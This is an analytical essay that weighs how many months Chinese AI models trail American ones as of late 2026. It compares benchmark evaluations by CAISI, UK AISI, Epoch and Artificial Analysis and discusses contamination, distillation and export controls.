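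The comparison with Opus 4.6 shows where DeepSeek's account and CAISI's differ. On GPQA-Diamond, a public test, V4 Pro scored 90 per cent and Opus 91. On the two held-out tests V4 Pro was far behind, scoring 44 per cent against 60 on PortBench and 46 against 63 on ARC-AGI-2.

Some of that contrast could be an artifact of the scoring scale, since score gaps shrink as models approach full marks. Converting the percentages into odds gives a rough check. Opus's odds of success were about 1.1 times V4 Pro's on GPQA-Diamond, 1.9 times on PortBench and twice on ARC-AGI-2, so most of the contrast remains.

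Contamination is an obvious possible explanation, because if V4 Pro had trained on public test questions or close copies of them, it would do worse on new ones. But this fits the other results less well, since V4 Pro also trailed Opus by an estimated 14 points on hacking exercises from an existing platform run by Arizona State University. V4 Pro may instead be a less even model, strong in mathematics and science but weak at hacking and unfamiliar software work.

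If contamination is the cause, people should distrust the public scores of all Chinese models. If V4 Pro's abilities are uneven, it did match two-month-old American models in some subjects, and the eight-month figure averages that short lag with a much longer one in others.

Wrong settings, which sometimes cause open-weight models to do poorly in outside evaluations, are a less likely explanation. CAISI ran the model with DeepSeek's recommended settings at maximum thinking effort and reproduced DeepSeek's own score on GPQA-Diamond. It also gave every model the same agent software and controlled how much text each could process.

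CAISI also gives eight months as the general gap between the two countries' trend lines, writing that the American frontier "tends to lead the PRC frontier by roughly 8 months." On Epoch's scale, V4 Pro has a similar lag but Kimi K2.6 has a much shorter one, so the figure for V4 Pro may overstate China's overall lag.

CAISI's July assessment of GLM-5.2 put the lag at six months, two months less than in May, but the lag may not have shrunk. The July assessment left out abstract reasoning, where V4 Pro had one of its worst results.

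### The evaluations of 2025

CAISI had found a similar pattern in 2025. That September it evaluated DeepSeek's R1, R1-0528 (an update of R1) and V3.1, and in November it tested Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking. In December it reprinted the DeepSeek scores beside Kimi's.

A knowledge test can miss a large gap in other skills, as R1's results show. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, R1 scored 87.5 per cent, close to GPT-5's 89.8. On Cybench, a set of hacking exercises, GPT-5 scored 73.5 per cent, more than four times R1's 16.7. DeepSeek's later models improved quickly on Cybench, with R1-0528 reaching 35.5 per cent and V3.1 reaching 40, while their MMLU-Pro scores rose by only a point and a half.

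CAISI called Kimi K2 Thinking the most capable Chinese model at its release on 6 November 2025, but only a modest improvement on DeepSeek V3.1. Both models scored 40 per cent on Cybench. On SWE-Bench Verified, which uses real software problems, Kimi K2 Thinking scored 56.2 per cent, compared with 54.8 for V3.1, 63 for GPT-5 and 66.7 for Claude Opus 4. It did beat GPT-5 in one of the two mathematics competitions, by 93.1 per cent to 91.8.

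In the evaluation, Kimi K2 Thinking trailed Opus 4, which had come out in May 2025, on all three agentic tests. The evaluation gives no lag in months, but the release dates imply one of more than five and a half months on those tests. Epoch's scale gives nearly seven months for the same model, so there is fair evidence that China was more than six months behind in late 2025.

Kimi K2 Thinking did badly on Cybench and SWE-Bench Verified even though both are public, which also complicates the premise about independent tests. In 2025, at least, the kind of task mattered as much as whether the developers could have seen the questions. An evaluator who gives heavy weight to hacking and long software tasks will find a longer lag than one who tests mathematics and general knowledge, even if neither test is held out.

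### Mythos Preview and the forward-looking lag

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview only to a limited group of partners, through Project Glasswing. The model would score about 161 on Epoch's capabilities index, well above Kimi K3, according to scaling01's conversion of figures from Anthropic's own version of the index.

A lag calculated backwards from Kimi K3 is based on when an American model first reached Kimi K3's level. It would be the same if Anthropic had never built Mythos Preview, which is more capable. If American laboratories make a large jump, a backward-looking lag won't reflect it until a Chinese model gets near the new level.

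The essay also estimates a forward-looking lag, the time China will need to match Mythos Preview. A line through the record-setting Chinese models reaches Mythos Preview's score of 161 on 7 March 2027, which would be 11 months after its launch. The uncertainty is wide, from about nine to 14 months. Moonshot and Z.ai have each improved faster than China's overall trend, and their own lines reach that score in late December 2026, which would make the lag 8.6 months for Moonshot and 8.8 for Z.ai.

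Events since July suggest that these forecasts were somewhat too long. If Moonshot had started from Epoch's later score for Kimi K3 and improved at the essay's rate of 13.8 points a year, it would have reached 161 in October, six and a half months after the launch. By 4 November, Kimi K3.1 Pro had passed Claude Fable 5 on the index that Raschka used. The essay rates Fable 5 only a point below Mythos Preview, so if it is a fair stand-in, a Chinese model took about seven months to match Mythos Preview.

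The seven-month lag is shorter than the forecast but still longer than six months. Raschka gives the same model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, a lag of 64 days. The figures differ because the seven months is the lag at Mythos Preview's level of ability, which China reached late and then passed, while Raschka calculates the lag at the higher level that Kimi K3.1 Pro reached. The seven-month figure is less reliable because it relies on a substitute for Mythos Preview and on scores from two different indexes.

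The essay gives further reasons to think that the usual estimates are too short. American laboratories test their models for safety more thoroughly before release, which in scaling01's view could add another month. Kimi K3 may also need many more parameters than American models of similar ability, and it uses more text to reason to an answer. The added month is a guess, though, and American companies mostly keep the size of their models secret. A larger model also costs more to run, but that cost can't simply be added to a lag in months.

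### Where the nine months came from

In late November 2026, an article on the technology site Tom's Hardware, *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026), gave a possible lag of "up to nine months" in its headline. The number, subject and date match an estimate from inside DeepSeek that had been in the news the day before.

DeepSeek researchers estimated in October that the lag could grow from between three and six months to nine months if distillation stopped completely, according to a report by The Information cited in Cornelißen's *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später* (2026). The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026) gives the same numbers and condition, and describes the estimate as internal.

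Nine months is therefore a forecast of how long the lag might be if Chinese developers could no longer train on the answers of American models. The same researchers put the current lag at three to six months, which contradicts the claim that it is already longer than six. Their two estimates also imply that distillation saves Chinese laboratories three to six months. DeepSeek's staff are in a good position to judge that, but the figures were published without a method or list of tests.

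The condition has become more realistic since September, when OpenAI and Anthropic strengthened their defences against distillation. Cornelißen reports that the companies now give suspicious requests worse answers or pass them to weaker models, and that Chinese researchers suspect hidden markers in the text. In September, Anthropic also said it had intercepted nearly 200 million exchanges with Claude that it linked to suspected distillation by Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai.

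There are some signs that defences against distillation are working. Z.ai had planned to release its next flagship, GLM-5.5, in November but missed the date, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). An anonymous source blamed the delay partly on better safeguards. Whether the delay means a longer lag depends on how good GLM-5.5 turns out to be and what American companies have released by the time it comes out.

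It will take a while to find out whether the forecast was right. On Raschka's index, the first American model to match Kimi K3.1 Pro came out on 1 September 2026. Even if no Chinese company releases a better model, the lag on that index can't reach nine months before June 2027.

### American computing power and the workarounds

China's limited supply of chips is the other reason to expect a longer lag. The Washington think tank CNAS, in *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), describes China's deficit in computing power as large and growing. Feith, on the Hudson Institute's website, estimates that Nvidia's best chips are five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's and could be 17 times as powerful by 2027. The online journal Just Security cites a Federal Reserve analysis from October 2025, which estimated that the United States had about 74 per cent of the world's high-end AI computing capacity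 and China had 14 per cent.

But the United States already had a large advantage in chips while Chinese models were gaining ground. On Epoch's index, the lag was 14 months in May 2024 and between four and eight months for each record-setting Chinese model of 2026. So the chip advantage alone can't make the lag grow.

Anthropic argues that a shortage of computing power does hold Chinese laboratories back, but that they have stayed close by exploiting loopholes in export controls and by large-scale distillation. Anthropic competes with these laboratories and would benefit from stricter controls, so its account needs independent support. The DeepSeek estimate provides some, at least for the claim about distillation.

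tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, make a similar division between "homegrown" and "US-derived" capabilities. The homegrown part comes from China's own chips, data and researchers. The American part includes smuggled chips, distillation and espionage. They want to know what the lag would be if American companies slowed down, and a lag measured today can't answer that, because it mixes the two parts. The distinction also helps with the forecast. If much of China's recent progress came from American models and chips, closing off access to them could lengthen the lag even if Chinese researchers worked just as well as before.

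One large loophole in US export controls began to close on 19 November 2026. Chinese companies had been using Nvidia chips without importing them, by renting them in other countries' data centres. A new US Commerce Department rule requires such data centres to have an export licence if they provide Chinese customers with more than the equivalent of about 750 Nvidia H100 chips. Cornelißen notes that data centres already serving such customers have 90 days to get one.

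Moonshot usually puts out a major release every six months. People familiar with the company told Reuters that it expects this interval to grow to 12 months or more if it loses all its overseas computing power, which would put the release of Kimi K4 around the middle of 2027. Tencent has also announced a delay to its next model, according to EconoTimes' *Chinese AI model development slows as US chip curbs tighten* (2026).

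Longer intervals between releases would increase some measures of the lag even if each new model were as close to the American frontier as the last. Suppose that Moonshot were China's only leading developer and that its models always came out four months behind. With six months between releases, the lag would grow from four months to ten before each new model, and average seven. With 12 months between releases, it would grow to 16 and average ten. In practice, other Chinese companies would fill some of the gaps, unless the same rule slowed them down too.

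### Averages, single models and forecasts

The estimates that people cite for a lag of more than six months describe quite different things:

| Estimate | Date | What it describes |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months | Data to December 2025 | Epoch's average since 2023 |
| 8 months | May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro, and the distance between CAISI's national trend lines |
| 6.1 months | July 2026 | Kimi K3 by trend line, with a preliminary score, from scaling01 |
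| 8.6 to 11 months | July 2026 | Forecast by scaling01 of the time China needs to match Mythos Preview |
| 9 months | October 2026 | Forecast by DeepSeek researchers if distillation stops completely |

Just Security correctly uses Epoch's average to describe how far Chinese models "have lagged" since 2023, but the average includes the long lags of 2024, so it is a poor guide to late 2026. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* puts the lag at "several months or more", which is too vague to show whether it is longer than six months.

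The figures of seven, eight and nine months were produced in different ways, so their increase from one date to the next doesn't necessarily show that China has been falling further behind. The first is an average over three years. The second comes mainly from one model, the best Chinese one that CAISI had tested, although Kimi K2.6 scored higher on Epoch's scale. The third is a forecast from people who believed the lag was six months or less when they made it.

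## The case that the lag is six months or less

The DeepSeek researchers who made the nine-month forecast put the current lag at three to six months. Many observers in the United States agree, and some think it is much shorter. On 18 July 2026, two days after Moonshot launched Kimi K3, Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, wrote a report called "China has caught up in frontier AI". *Why China's open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety* (Shen, 2026) reports that Fedasiuk thought K3 had overturned the "conventional wisdom" that the best Chinese models were six to eight months behind. He wrote that the gap had closed to "something approaching a matter of weeks".

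The Algorithmic Bridge's *Moonshot is Chinese But Its AI Models Are From Another Planet* went further and put the lag at "zero months, zero weeks". Nathan Lambert was more cautious in his newsletter Interconnects, where he thought the lag had shrunk from a much-debated six to nine months to perhaps three to five. These claims need different evidence. For the lag to be a few weeks, K3 must be better than every American model that was more than a few weeks old in July, whereas for a lag of three to five months it only has to be better than the American models of the previous winter.

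K3 also surprised analysts, who hadn't expected a Chinese model as powerful as Claude Fable 5 until early 2027 (Fortune, 2026). The Decoder's *Just like Deepseek, China's Kimi K3 is forcing Western AI labs* reports that about a week before the launch, the research firm SemiAnalysis had called Chinese laboratories "simply too compute poor to truly reach the frontier". Lambert thinks K3 is better evidence of lasting strength than DeepSeek's R1 was, because DeepSeek had been very quick to adopt one new idea, the reasoning model, whereas Moonshot had done well at the ordinary work of improving data, algorithms and tools on a larger scale. If he is right, Chinese companies should be able to repeat Moonshot's success.

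### GLM-5.2 and the six-month estimate

CAISI's assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2, dated 8 July, supports a lag of six months or less, and CAISI is a US government body with no obvious reason to flatter a Chinese company. CAISI found that the model, released on 16 June, was similar in overall ability to GPT-5.2, from December 2025, which makes the lag about six months. In cybersecurity, the closest match was Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, which makes the lag about four months.

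Z.ai had claimed more, placing GLM-5.2 roughly between Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 4.8 on coding. Opus 4.8 had been released only 19 days earlier. CAISI agreed that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model for coding. But on PortBench, CAISI's unpublished software test, GLM-5.2 scored 42 per cent, compared with 61 per cent for Opus 4.8 and 44 per cent for DeepSeek V4 Pro.

The test conditions were fair to Z.ai. CAISI used the company's recommended settings and reproduced two of its published results. It also used Z.ai's own prompt for the mathematics problems, because scores were 5 to 10 per cent lower without it.

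The six-month estimate still has a wide margin of error. GLM-5.2 beat V4 Pro on six of the eight tests for which CAISI lists both models. It led by seven points on hacking exercises, but its other wins were by about two points or less. Yet CAISI matched V4 Pro with GPT-5, from August 2025, and GLM-5.2 with a model four months newer. Since small differences in scores can shift the match by four months, the true lag could easily be a month or two longer or shorter.

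Other indexes already gave much shorter lags in June. *How far behind is open-source AI?*, by yaroslavvb, includes a chart based on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, on which GLM-5.2 matched GPT-5.4 and was 3.4 months behind. The contrast is even greater for V4 Pro, which was 2.2 months behind on the chart but eight months behind according to CAISI.

### Which American models Kimi K3 had caught

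Moonshot's Kimi K3, launched on 16 July, scored 57 on the Intelligence Index, behind Claude Fable 5 (60) and GPT-5.6 Sol (59) and ahead of Claude Opus 4.8 (56). Artificial Analysis (2026) described K3 as comparable to Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, and noted that six laboratories now had a model above 50, up from two in early June.

Only two public American models scored higher than K3, and the older of them, Fable 5, had been out for 37 days. That is the simplest argument for a lag of "weeks". But the length of the lag depends heavily on which American model is the starting point:

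| American model | Released in 2026 | Days before Kimi K3 | Reason for choosing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 9 July | 7 | Newest model above K3 on the Intelligence Index |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9 June | 37 | First public model above K3 on that index |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 28 May | 49 | Best earlier model just below K3 on that index |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 April | 84 | First model to match K3 on the Progress Index |
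| Claude Mythos Preview | 7 April | 100 | More capable than K3, but limited to selected partners |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 5 March | 133 | First model to match K3 on Epoch's index |

Seven days is too short by any method, because Anthropic had already passed K3's level a month before GPT-5.6 Sol, which was also better than K3, came out. Counting from Fable 5 fits the definition of a lag if only public models count. If Mythos Preview counts too, the lag is at least 100 days. Mythos Preview would almost certainly have scored more than 57, since scaling01 rates it slightly above Fable 5.

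Raschka compared models over time using the Progress Index, a second index from Artificial Analysis, because the tests in the Intelligence Index change between versions. He puts K3 95 days behind, which matches the time from GPT-5.5's release on 23 April to 27 July, when Moonshot published K3's weights. But customers could use K3 from 16 July, so the lag is 84 days in a comparison between countries.

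Artificial Analysis's two indexes therefore give lags of 37 and 84 days for K3, because GPT-5.5 scores slightly below it on one index and level with it or slightly above on the other. The firm called the two models comparable, so neither result is obviously wrong. On Epoch's index, which covers a broader range of abilities, the lag is 133 days, or 4.4 months. All three figures are under six months, but only the Intelligence Index supports Fedasiuk's "matter of weeks", and only if Mythos Preview is excluded.

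### Voting sites and private tests

K3 did best on the voting site Arena. It took first place in front-end coding (building the parts of a website that people see), ahead of Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. It also beat Opus 4.8 in the general text ranking and cost 40 per cent less, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). China had no lag in front-end coding that week, as judged by Arena's voters, but the front-end ranking can't establish the headline's broader claim about America's whole lead in AI.

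The AA-Briefcase test is better evidence. Artificial Analysis built it from realistic office tasks with thousands of complicated input files, and keeps all the data private, so K3 can't have trained on the answers. K3 scored 1543 on an Elo scale, second only to Fable 5's 1574, according to Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3* (2026). On the usual Elo scale, a 31-point lead means Fable 5 would win about 54 of 100 comparisons. Kimi K2.6, released three months before K3, scored 727 points lower.

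This result weakens the argument that Chinese models look good only on public tests. But K3 took nearly an hour per task and cost more to run than Opus 4.8. According to scaling01, it also still trailed GPT-5.2 Pro, which was seven months old, on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. So the strongest evidence for a lag of weeks covers office work and coding, not advanced mathematics.

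### An estimate of four to six months

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes an AI newsletter as thezvi, estimated in *On Kimi K3* that the model was at least four months behind the best closed models. His median guess was six months. He agreed that the lag was the shortest yet but called the Axios headline wrong.

Mowshowitz estimated a longer lag than the Intelligence Index implies, for several reasons. Moonshot had run all its benchmarks at maximum effort, which lets a model write far more text before it answers. He also expected K3 to do somewhat worse in practice than on tests. He thought Moonshot was further behind in pre-training, the first and most expensive stage, than in the later training that teaches a model to carry out tasks. He cited Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, who put K3's pre-training about eight months behind.

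K3's preliminary score on Epoch's index was exactly on the Chinese trend line, so he also concluded that K3 was roughly what anyone should have expected from a Chinese model that month. Epoch later gave K3 a higher score, which shortened the trend-line lag to about five months. The new score doesn't affect his point about practical performance, but judging by Epoch's index, it makes a lag of four or five months more likely than six.

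Dean Ball, who works for OpenAI, offered a similar estimate from his own use of K3. He found it about as good at agentic coding as the best public models of the first quarter of 2026, which implies a lag of three and a half to six and a half months. OpenAI competes with Moonshot, but Ball also called K3 "a very good model" and didn't think distillation could explain its performance.

Mowshowitz adds that the months are "denser" than they used to be. American models are improving faster, so a five-month lag now represents more progress than it did two years ago. China can therefore shorten its lag without narrowing the gap in ability. The shorter lag is still real, but the gap in ability also matters for judging what the leading model can do that the follower can't.

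### Whether the July narrowing lasted

At first, K3 seemed to fall further behind. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 and then Fable 5.1, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. Artificial Analysis also replaced some of its tests, which lowered everyone's scores. On version 4.3 of the Intelligence Index, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra shared the lead with 53, Opus 5 had 51 and Fable 5 had 50, according to a post that The Code archived. K3 had 44, according to Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3 vs GPT-5.6 Sol*. It had trailed Fable 5 by three points in July and now trailed it by six. Scores on the two versions aren't directly comparable, but K3 evidently did worse against Fable 5 on the new tests.

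On 23 October, Moonshot launched Kimi K3.1 Pro. *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) describes it as a post-trained version of K3, meaning that Moonshot trained the existing model further instead of building a new one. It scored 55. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) reports that this was behind only Claude Opus 5.5, with 58, and ahead of Fable 5.1, GPT-6 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Argon, all with 53.

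Fable 5.1 shared the lead on the Intelligence Index with a score of 53 after its release on 1 September, so no American model can have reached 55 before then. K3.1 Pro's lag on that index was therefore less than 52 days. On the Progress Index, its lag was 52 days at launch, compared with 84 days for K3. Raschka's figure of 64 days is longer because it runs to the release of the weights. By the Progress Index, the narrowing seen in July had continued.

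K3.1 Pro also shows that China took at most 136 days, or four and a half months, to pass Fable 5 on the Progress Index. Fable 5 had led the Intelligence Index when K3 came out, and analysts had expected China to need until early 2027 to pass it.

In Epoch's data, the four Chinese models that set records between April and July all had lags of 4.4 to 5.2 months by matching, and K3's was the shortest. On the broadest index, China had therefore been about five months behind since April, and K3 narrowed the gap only slightly. The bigger change in July was that more people in Washington and Silicon Valley noticed how small the gap was.

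The American companies have pulled ahead again since October. At launch, K3.1 Pro was three points behind the leader of the Intelligence Index. By 4 December it trailed the top closed models by 11 to 12 points, according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026). On the Progress Index, it was 93 days behind by 3 December.

The 93-day figure may overstate China's lag. Raschka's comparison leaves out Alibaba's Qwen4-Max because it is a closed model. Bloomberg reported that Alibaba claimed the model's performance rivals that of Anthropic's and OpenAI's models. If that is roughly true, Qwen4-Max may have replaced K3.1 Pro as the best Chinese model. But companies often choose comparisons that suit them, as Z.ai's claims for GLM-5.2 showed.

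### One well-timed release or several strong companies

Critics of Fedasiuk's view object that it relies on measurements taken when China looks strongest. Mowshowitz points out that China appears to fall one day further behind each day that no Chinese company releases a better model, then suddenly seems to catch up when one does. He lists ten occasions between R1 and K3 when a new release brought, or could have brought, renewed alarm in Washington.

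K3's timing also helped its ranking. It came out a week after GPT-5.6 Sol but before Opus 5, GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, which soon pushed it out of the top three. Even the Axios article said that Opus 5 and GPT-6 could "restore some distance at the frontier".

Raschka's dates show that the measured lag can depend heavily on the day chosen. If Moonshot had been the only Chinese developer, China's lag on the Progress Index would have been 84 days when K3 came out. It would have grown to 183 days, or about six months, by 23 October, then dropped to 52 days later that day when K3.1 Pro launched. By 3 December it would have been 93 days.

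The average lag from 16 July to 3 December is about 116 days, or just under four months. So the objection holds against "a matter of weeks", but it doesn't show a lag of more than six months on this index.

Defenders of the shorter estimate reply that Moonshot isn't the only Chinese developer. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, contrasts America's three frontier developers with a changing group of dozens in China. Fewer than dozens have a model near the frontier, but several certainly do. When Lambert ranked laboratories by their best model in July, Moonshot came third and Z.ai fifth, both ahead of Google DeepMind in seventh, and Alibaba came eighth.

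Competition between these companies shortens the wait for a better Chinese model. The six models that set Chinese records on Epoch's index in 2026 came out 34 days apart on average, while Moonshot's three were 85 days apart. Because several developers release models at different times, the lag has less time to grow between releases.

This seems to have continued after July. Within days of K3's launch, Alibaba announced Qwen3.8 Max Preview, which it claimed was second only to Fable 5, according to NDTV. When K3.1 Pro came out in October, it overtook GPT-6 Astra on the Intelligence Index, along with two other Chinese models, Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6-Pro and a new version of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. If either of those two had already passed K3, China's real lag just before K3.1 Pro's launch was shorter than the six months calculated from Moonshot's releases alone.

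The reply is strongest if the companies' setbacks are independent, so that when one is late, another can release something better. But they all need advanced chips, and new American rules on renting computing power abroad could delay several of them at once. In September, Samm Sacks of the Johns Hopkins School of Advanced International Studies called the gap "narrow and fragile", according to the Associated Press.

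Fedasiuk has since argued, in *The Looming Closure of China's AI Frontier* (October 2026), that China's most powerful models are unlikely to remain freely downloadable. If he is right, comparisons like Raschka's will increasingly leave out the best Chinese models. Testers could still use models that the companies sell as a service, but they couldn't run them on their own computers, as CAISI did with GLM-5.2.

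## Why different tests of the same models disagree

When Moonshot launched Kimi K3 in July 2026, the model ranked third in the world on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index. A week later, the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and its US counterpart, CAISI, published a much weaker result. In their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), K3 scored 32 per cent on ExploitBench, a public set of 41 hacking tasks. The leading American models averaged about 76 per cent, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. They fully completed 20 of the tasks on average, while K3 completed none.

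The testers also had the models attempt a 32-step simulated attack on a company network. K3 reached step 17 on average, and the leading American models reached 28.5. Later steps take longer and need more specialist knowledge, according to TechInformed, so the difference in skill is probably larger than it appears from those averages.

UK AISI and CAISI called the results preliminary. K3's hosting arrangements limited them to a few tests, and they estimated its overall cyber ability from ExploitBench alone. They also switched off the American models' system-level safeguards, which block many hacking requests, to measure those models' full ability. Ordinary customers use the American models with the safeguards on, so the scores are a poor guide to how much help a customer could get from each model.

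This result is also a gap in scores, and it looks much smaller when measured as a lag in time. In its assessment of GLM-5.2 earlier that month, CAISI gave GPT-5.5 a score of 41 per cent on ExploitBench. GPT-5.5 came out 84 days before K3, so an American model had passed K3's level at least that long before K3's release. K3 did better than GLM-5.2, which CAISI had judged comparable in cybersecurity to Claude Opus 4.6, released in February. These results suggest a cyber lag of roughly three to five months, in line with K3's lag of 4.4 months on Epoch's index.

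That estimate is rough because the two sets of tests were not identical. GLM-5.2 scored 21 per cent on ExploitBench in the first and 24 per cent in the second. But the estimate shows how a model a few months behind the leaders can score less than half as much as they do if they have just improved very quickly. UK AISI says Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, both from April, brought some of the largest jumps in cyber ability it had seen.

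### Contamination and practice for the test

People usually suspect contamination when a model does well on public tests and badly on new ones. Developers train models on text from the web, where people post and discuss benchmark questions. Unless the developer filters this material out, a model can learn the answers instead of the skill being tested. Filters catch exact copies more easily than translations or rewordings.

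Developers can also train a model on thousands of exercises that resemble a benchmark, or keep adjusting it until its score goes up. The model then becomes good at that kind of task, but its score is a poor guide to how well it does other tasks.

*How far behind are open models?* provides the broadest evidence for both problems. It finds that open-weight models lag closed ones by 8–10 months on private tests and 4–6 months on public ones. The paper divides each benchmark into score thresholds, usually five points apart, and counts the months between the first closed model and the first open-weight model to cross each one. Limiting the comparison to Chinese open-weight models made little difference after mid-2024. The paper suggests that developers of open-weight models both fail to filter some test questions out of their training data and train for the tests.

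But the private tests could show a longer lag for reasons other than contamination. Open-weight models were furthest behind in reasoning, and all three reasoning benchmarks were private, so a real weakness in reasoning would look the same as contamination. Some of the private tests also weren't completely private. OpenAI had access to FrontierMath material, and the ARC-AGI tasks passed through the model developers' systems during testing. If this exposure raised any scores, it would mostly have raised American ones and made the lag look longer than it was.

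Results from CAISI show how hard it is to identify contamination from scores alone. Its July 2026 assessment has five models' results on two software tests, one public and one held-out:

| Model | SWE-Bench Verified (public) | PortBench (held-out) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 81.0% | 78.0% | 3.0 points |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 89.6% | 80.1% | 9.5 points |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 87.1% | 60.7% | 26.4 points |
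| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 73.6% | 43.8% | 29.8 points |
| GLM-5.2 | 75.3% | 41.7% | 33.6 points |

The two Chinese models have the largest differences between the two tests, but the difference for Opus 4.8 is nearly as large. It beat GPT-5.5 by six points on the public test, SWE-Bench Verified, and trailed it by 17 on the held-out one, PortBench. Either Anthropic's training data was contaminated too, or fixing bugs and rewriting a program in another language are fairly separate skills. Separate skills are the more likely explanation, because Anthropic's Mythos Preview has a much smaller difference. PortBench is therefore good evidence that DeepSeek and Z.ai are behind at this kind of work, but weak evidence that they trained on test questions.

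Old tests can also favour the models that are behind, even without contamination. SemiAnalysis' *Are Open Models Catching Up?* argues that open-weight models catch up with one generation of closed models just as the leaders move on to the next. By December 2024, DeepSeek V3 had almost matched GPT-4o on a composite of benchmarks, scoring 94.1 to GPT-4o's 95.5. But OpenAI had already released o1, a reasoning model, and the benchmarks predated reasoning models.

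### Scores that developers choose and measure themselves

A company can test a model on dozens of benchmarks and publish only the flattering results, without inventing anything. According to CAISI, for example, V4 Pro did worse on several tests missing from DeepSeek's report.

A missing score doesn't always mean a model is weak in that area. Z.ai published no cybersecurity scores for GLM-5.2, but CAISI found that the model's lag was shorter in cybersecurity than in overall ability.

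Developers also tend to report higher scores for their models than other people get on the same tests. *Close, But How Close?* (Donahue, 2026) compared the two in 194 cases and found that developers' scores were 5 percentage points higher on average (95 per cent confidence interval: 3.5 to 6.6). Contamination can't easily explain this, because a model that has seen the questions would have the same advantage whoever tests it. More likely, developers use better prompts or give the model more attempts or more time to reason.

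American and Chinese developers did not differ significantly in how much they overstated their scores. SPAR, the research programme that published the study, gives a p-value of 0.29 on the main results page and 0.13 on another, both well above the usual threshold of 0.05. The result doesn't support distrusting Chinese companies' scores more than American ones, although 194 comparisons could miss a modest difference.

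If Chinese and American companies overstate their scores equally, the errors mostly cancel out when each company's own figures are compared, but not when a newspaper compares a Chinese company's launch-day score with an independent score for an American model. A five-point overstatement would exceed the difference between o1 and R1 on GPQA.

Donahue also calculated the score gap between the countries' best models in three ways, using data from February 2026. The gap was 6.8 per cent on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, 3 to 5 per cent on the Epoch Capabilities Index, and 1.4 per cent on his own scale, which uses item response theory and only independent scores. He treats this fivefold range as his main finding about the gap, but part of the range comes from expressing scales with different zero points as percentages.

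He attributes the smallest figure to the absence of self-reported inflation in independent scores. That is hard to reconcile with his finding that inflation is equal in both countries, because removing it should then leave the gap about the same. The choice of benchmarks may matter more. Of the several hundred benchmarks in his data, only 15 had enough scores from both developers and independent testers to compare.

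### What distillation passes on

A model trained on a stronger model's answers gets many training examples of whatever the developer asked about and few of anything else. It could therefore look close to the best American models on common tasks and weak on rare ones. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) concluded in November that much of China's apparent progress comes from capabilities extracted from American models.

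Distillation, or training one model on another's answers, can help much more on some tests than on others. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) examines small Qwen models that DeepSeek trained on R1's answers. Matching their scores without distillation would have taken several times as much training compute on GPQA, and at least a hundred times as much on the mathematics benchmark MATH. Epoch AI also warns that distilled models may do well on particular benchmarks but worse in general. OpenAI's "mini" models, for example, are often weak at recalling facts.

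Raw percentages can exaggerate this unevenness. One of the distilled Qwen models scored 92.8 per cent on MATH, close to R1's 97.3, but only 49.1 on GPQA, far below R1's 71.5. Measured in odds, the two gaps are almost the same, with R1's odds of success 2.8 times the smaller model's on MATH and 2.6 times on GPQA. The percentage gap is smaller on MATH because the test was easy enough for both models to score near the maximum.

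The Decoder suggests that distillation may explain K3's poor result in the joint cyber test. The White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, had accused Moonshot of training K3 on answers from Anthropic's Fable model. Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking requests, so anyone collecting Claude's answers would get many examples of ordinary programming but very few of the skills ExploitBench measures.

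That could be right, but GLM-5.2 doesn't fit the theory well. Anthropic has accused Z.ai of distillation too, yet GLM-5.2's lag was shorter in cybersecurity than overall. If the filters had left a gap in its training, its cyber lag should have been longer. Fable 5 had also been public for only 37 days when K3 came out, so Moonshot could have used Fable 5's answers in the last stages of training, but hardly for the whole model. And if K3's cyber lag was only three to five months, it doesn't need a special explanation.

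### Short tasks and long ones

In July 2026, shortly before K3's weights came out, UK AISI published its own comparison of open-weight and closed models, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* AISI tested GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro and put the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten months in its internal tests of models from January to September 2025.

The results differ largely because the tests use tasks of different lengths. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models released four months earlier, and V4 Pro was five months behind. On the long simulated attack that UK AISI later gave to K3, GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. V4 Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been a leading model for cyber work.

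Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, thinks this fits a wider pattern. He writes in *Import AI 465* (2026) that open-weight models can look strong but lack some of the "generalization magic juice" of closed ones. Nathan Lambert, who unlike Clark does not work for a competitor of the Chinese laboratories, holds a similar view. According to 4o4 AI's *My bets on open models, mid-2026*, he considers open-weight developers very good at keeping up on established benchmarks but finds closed models "more robust and generally useful" than open ones with similar scores.

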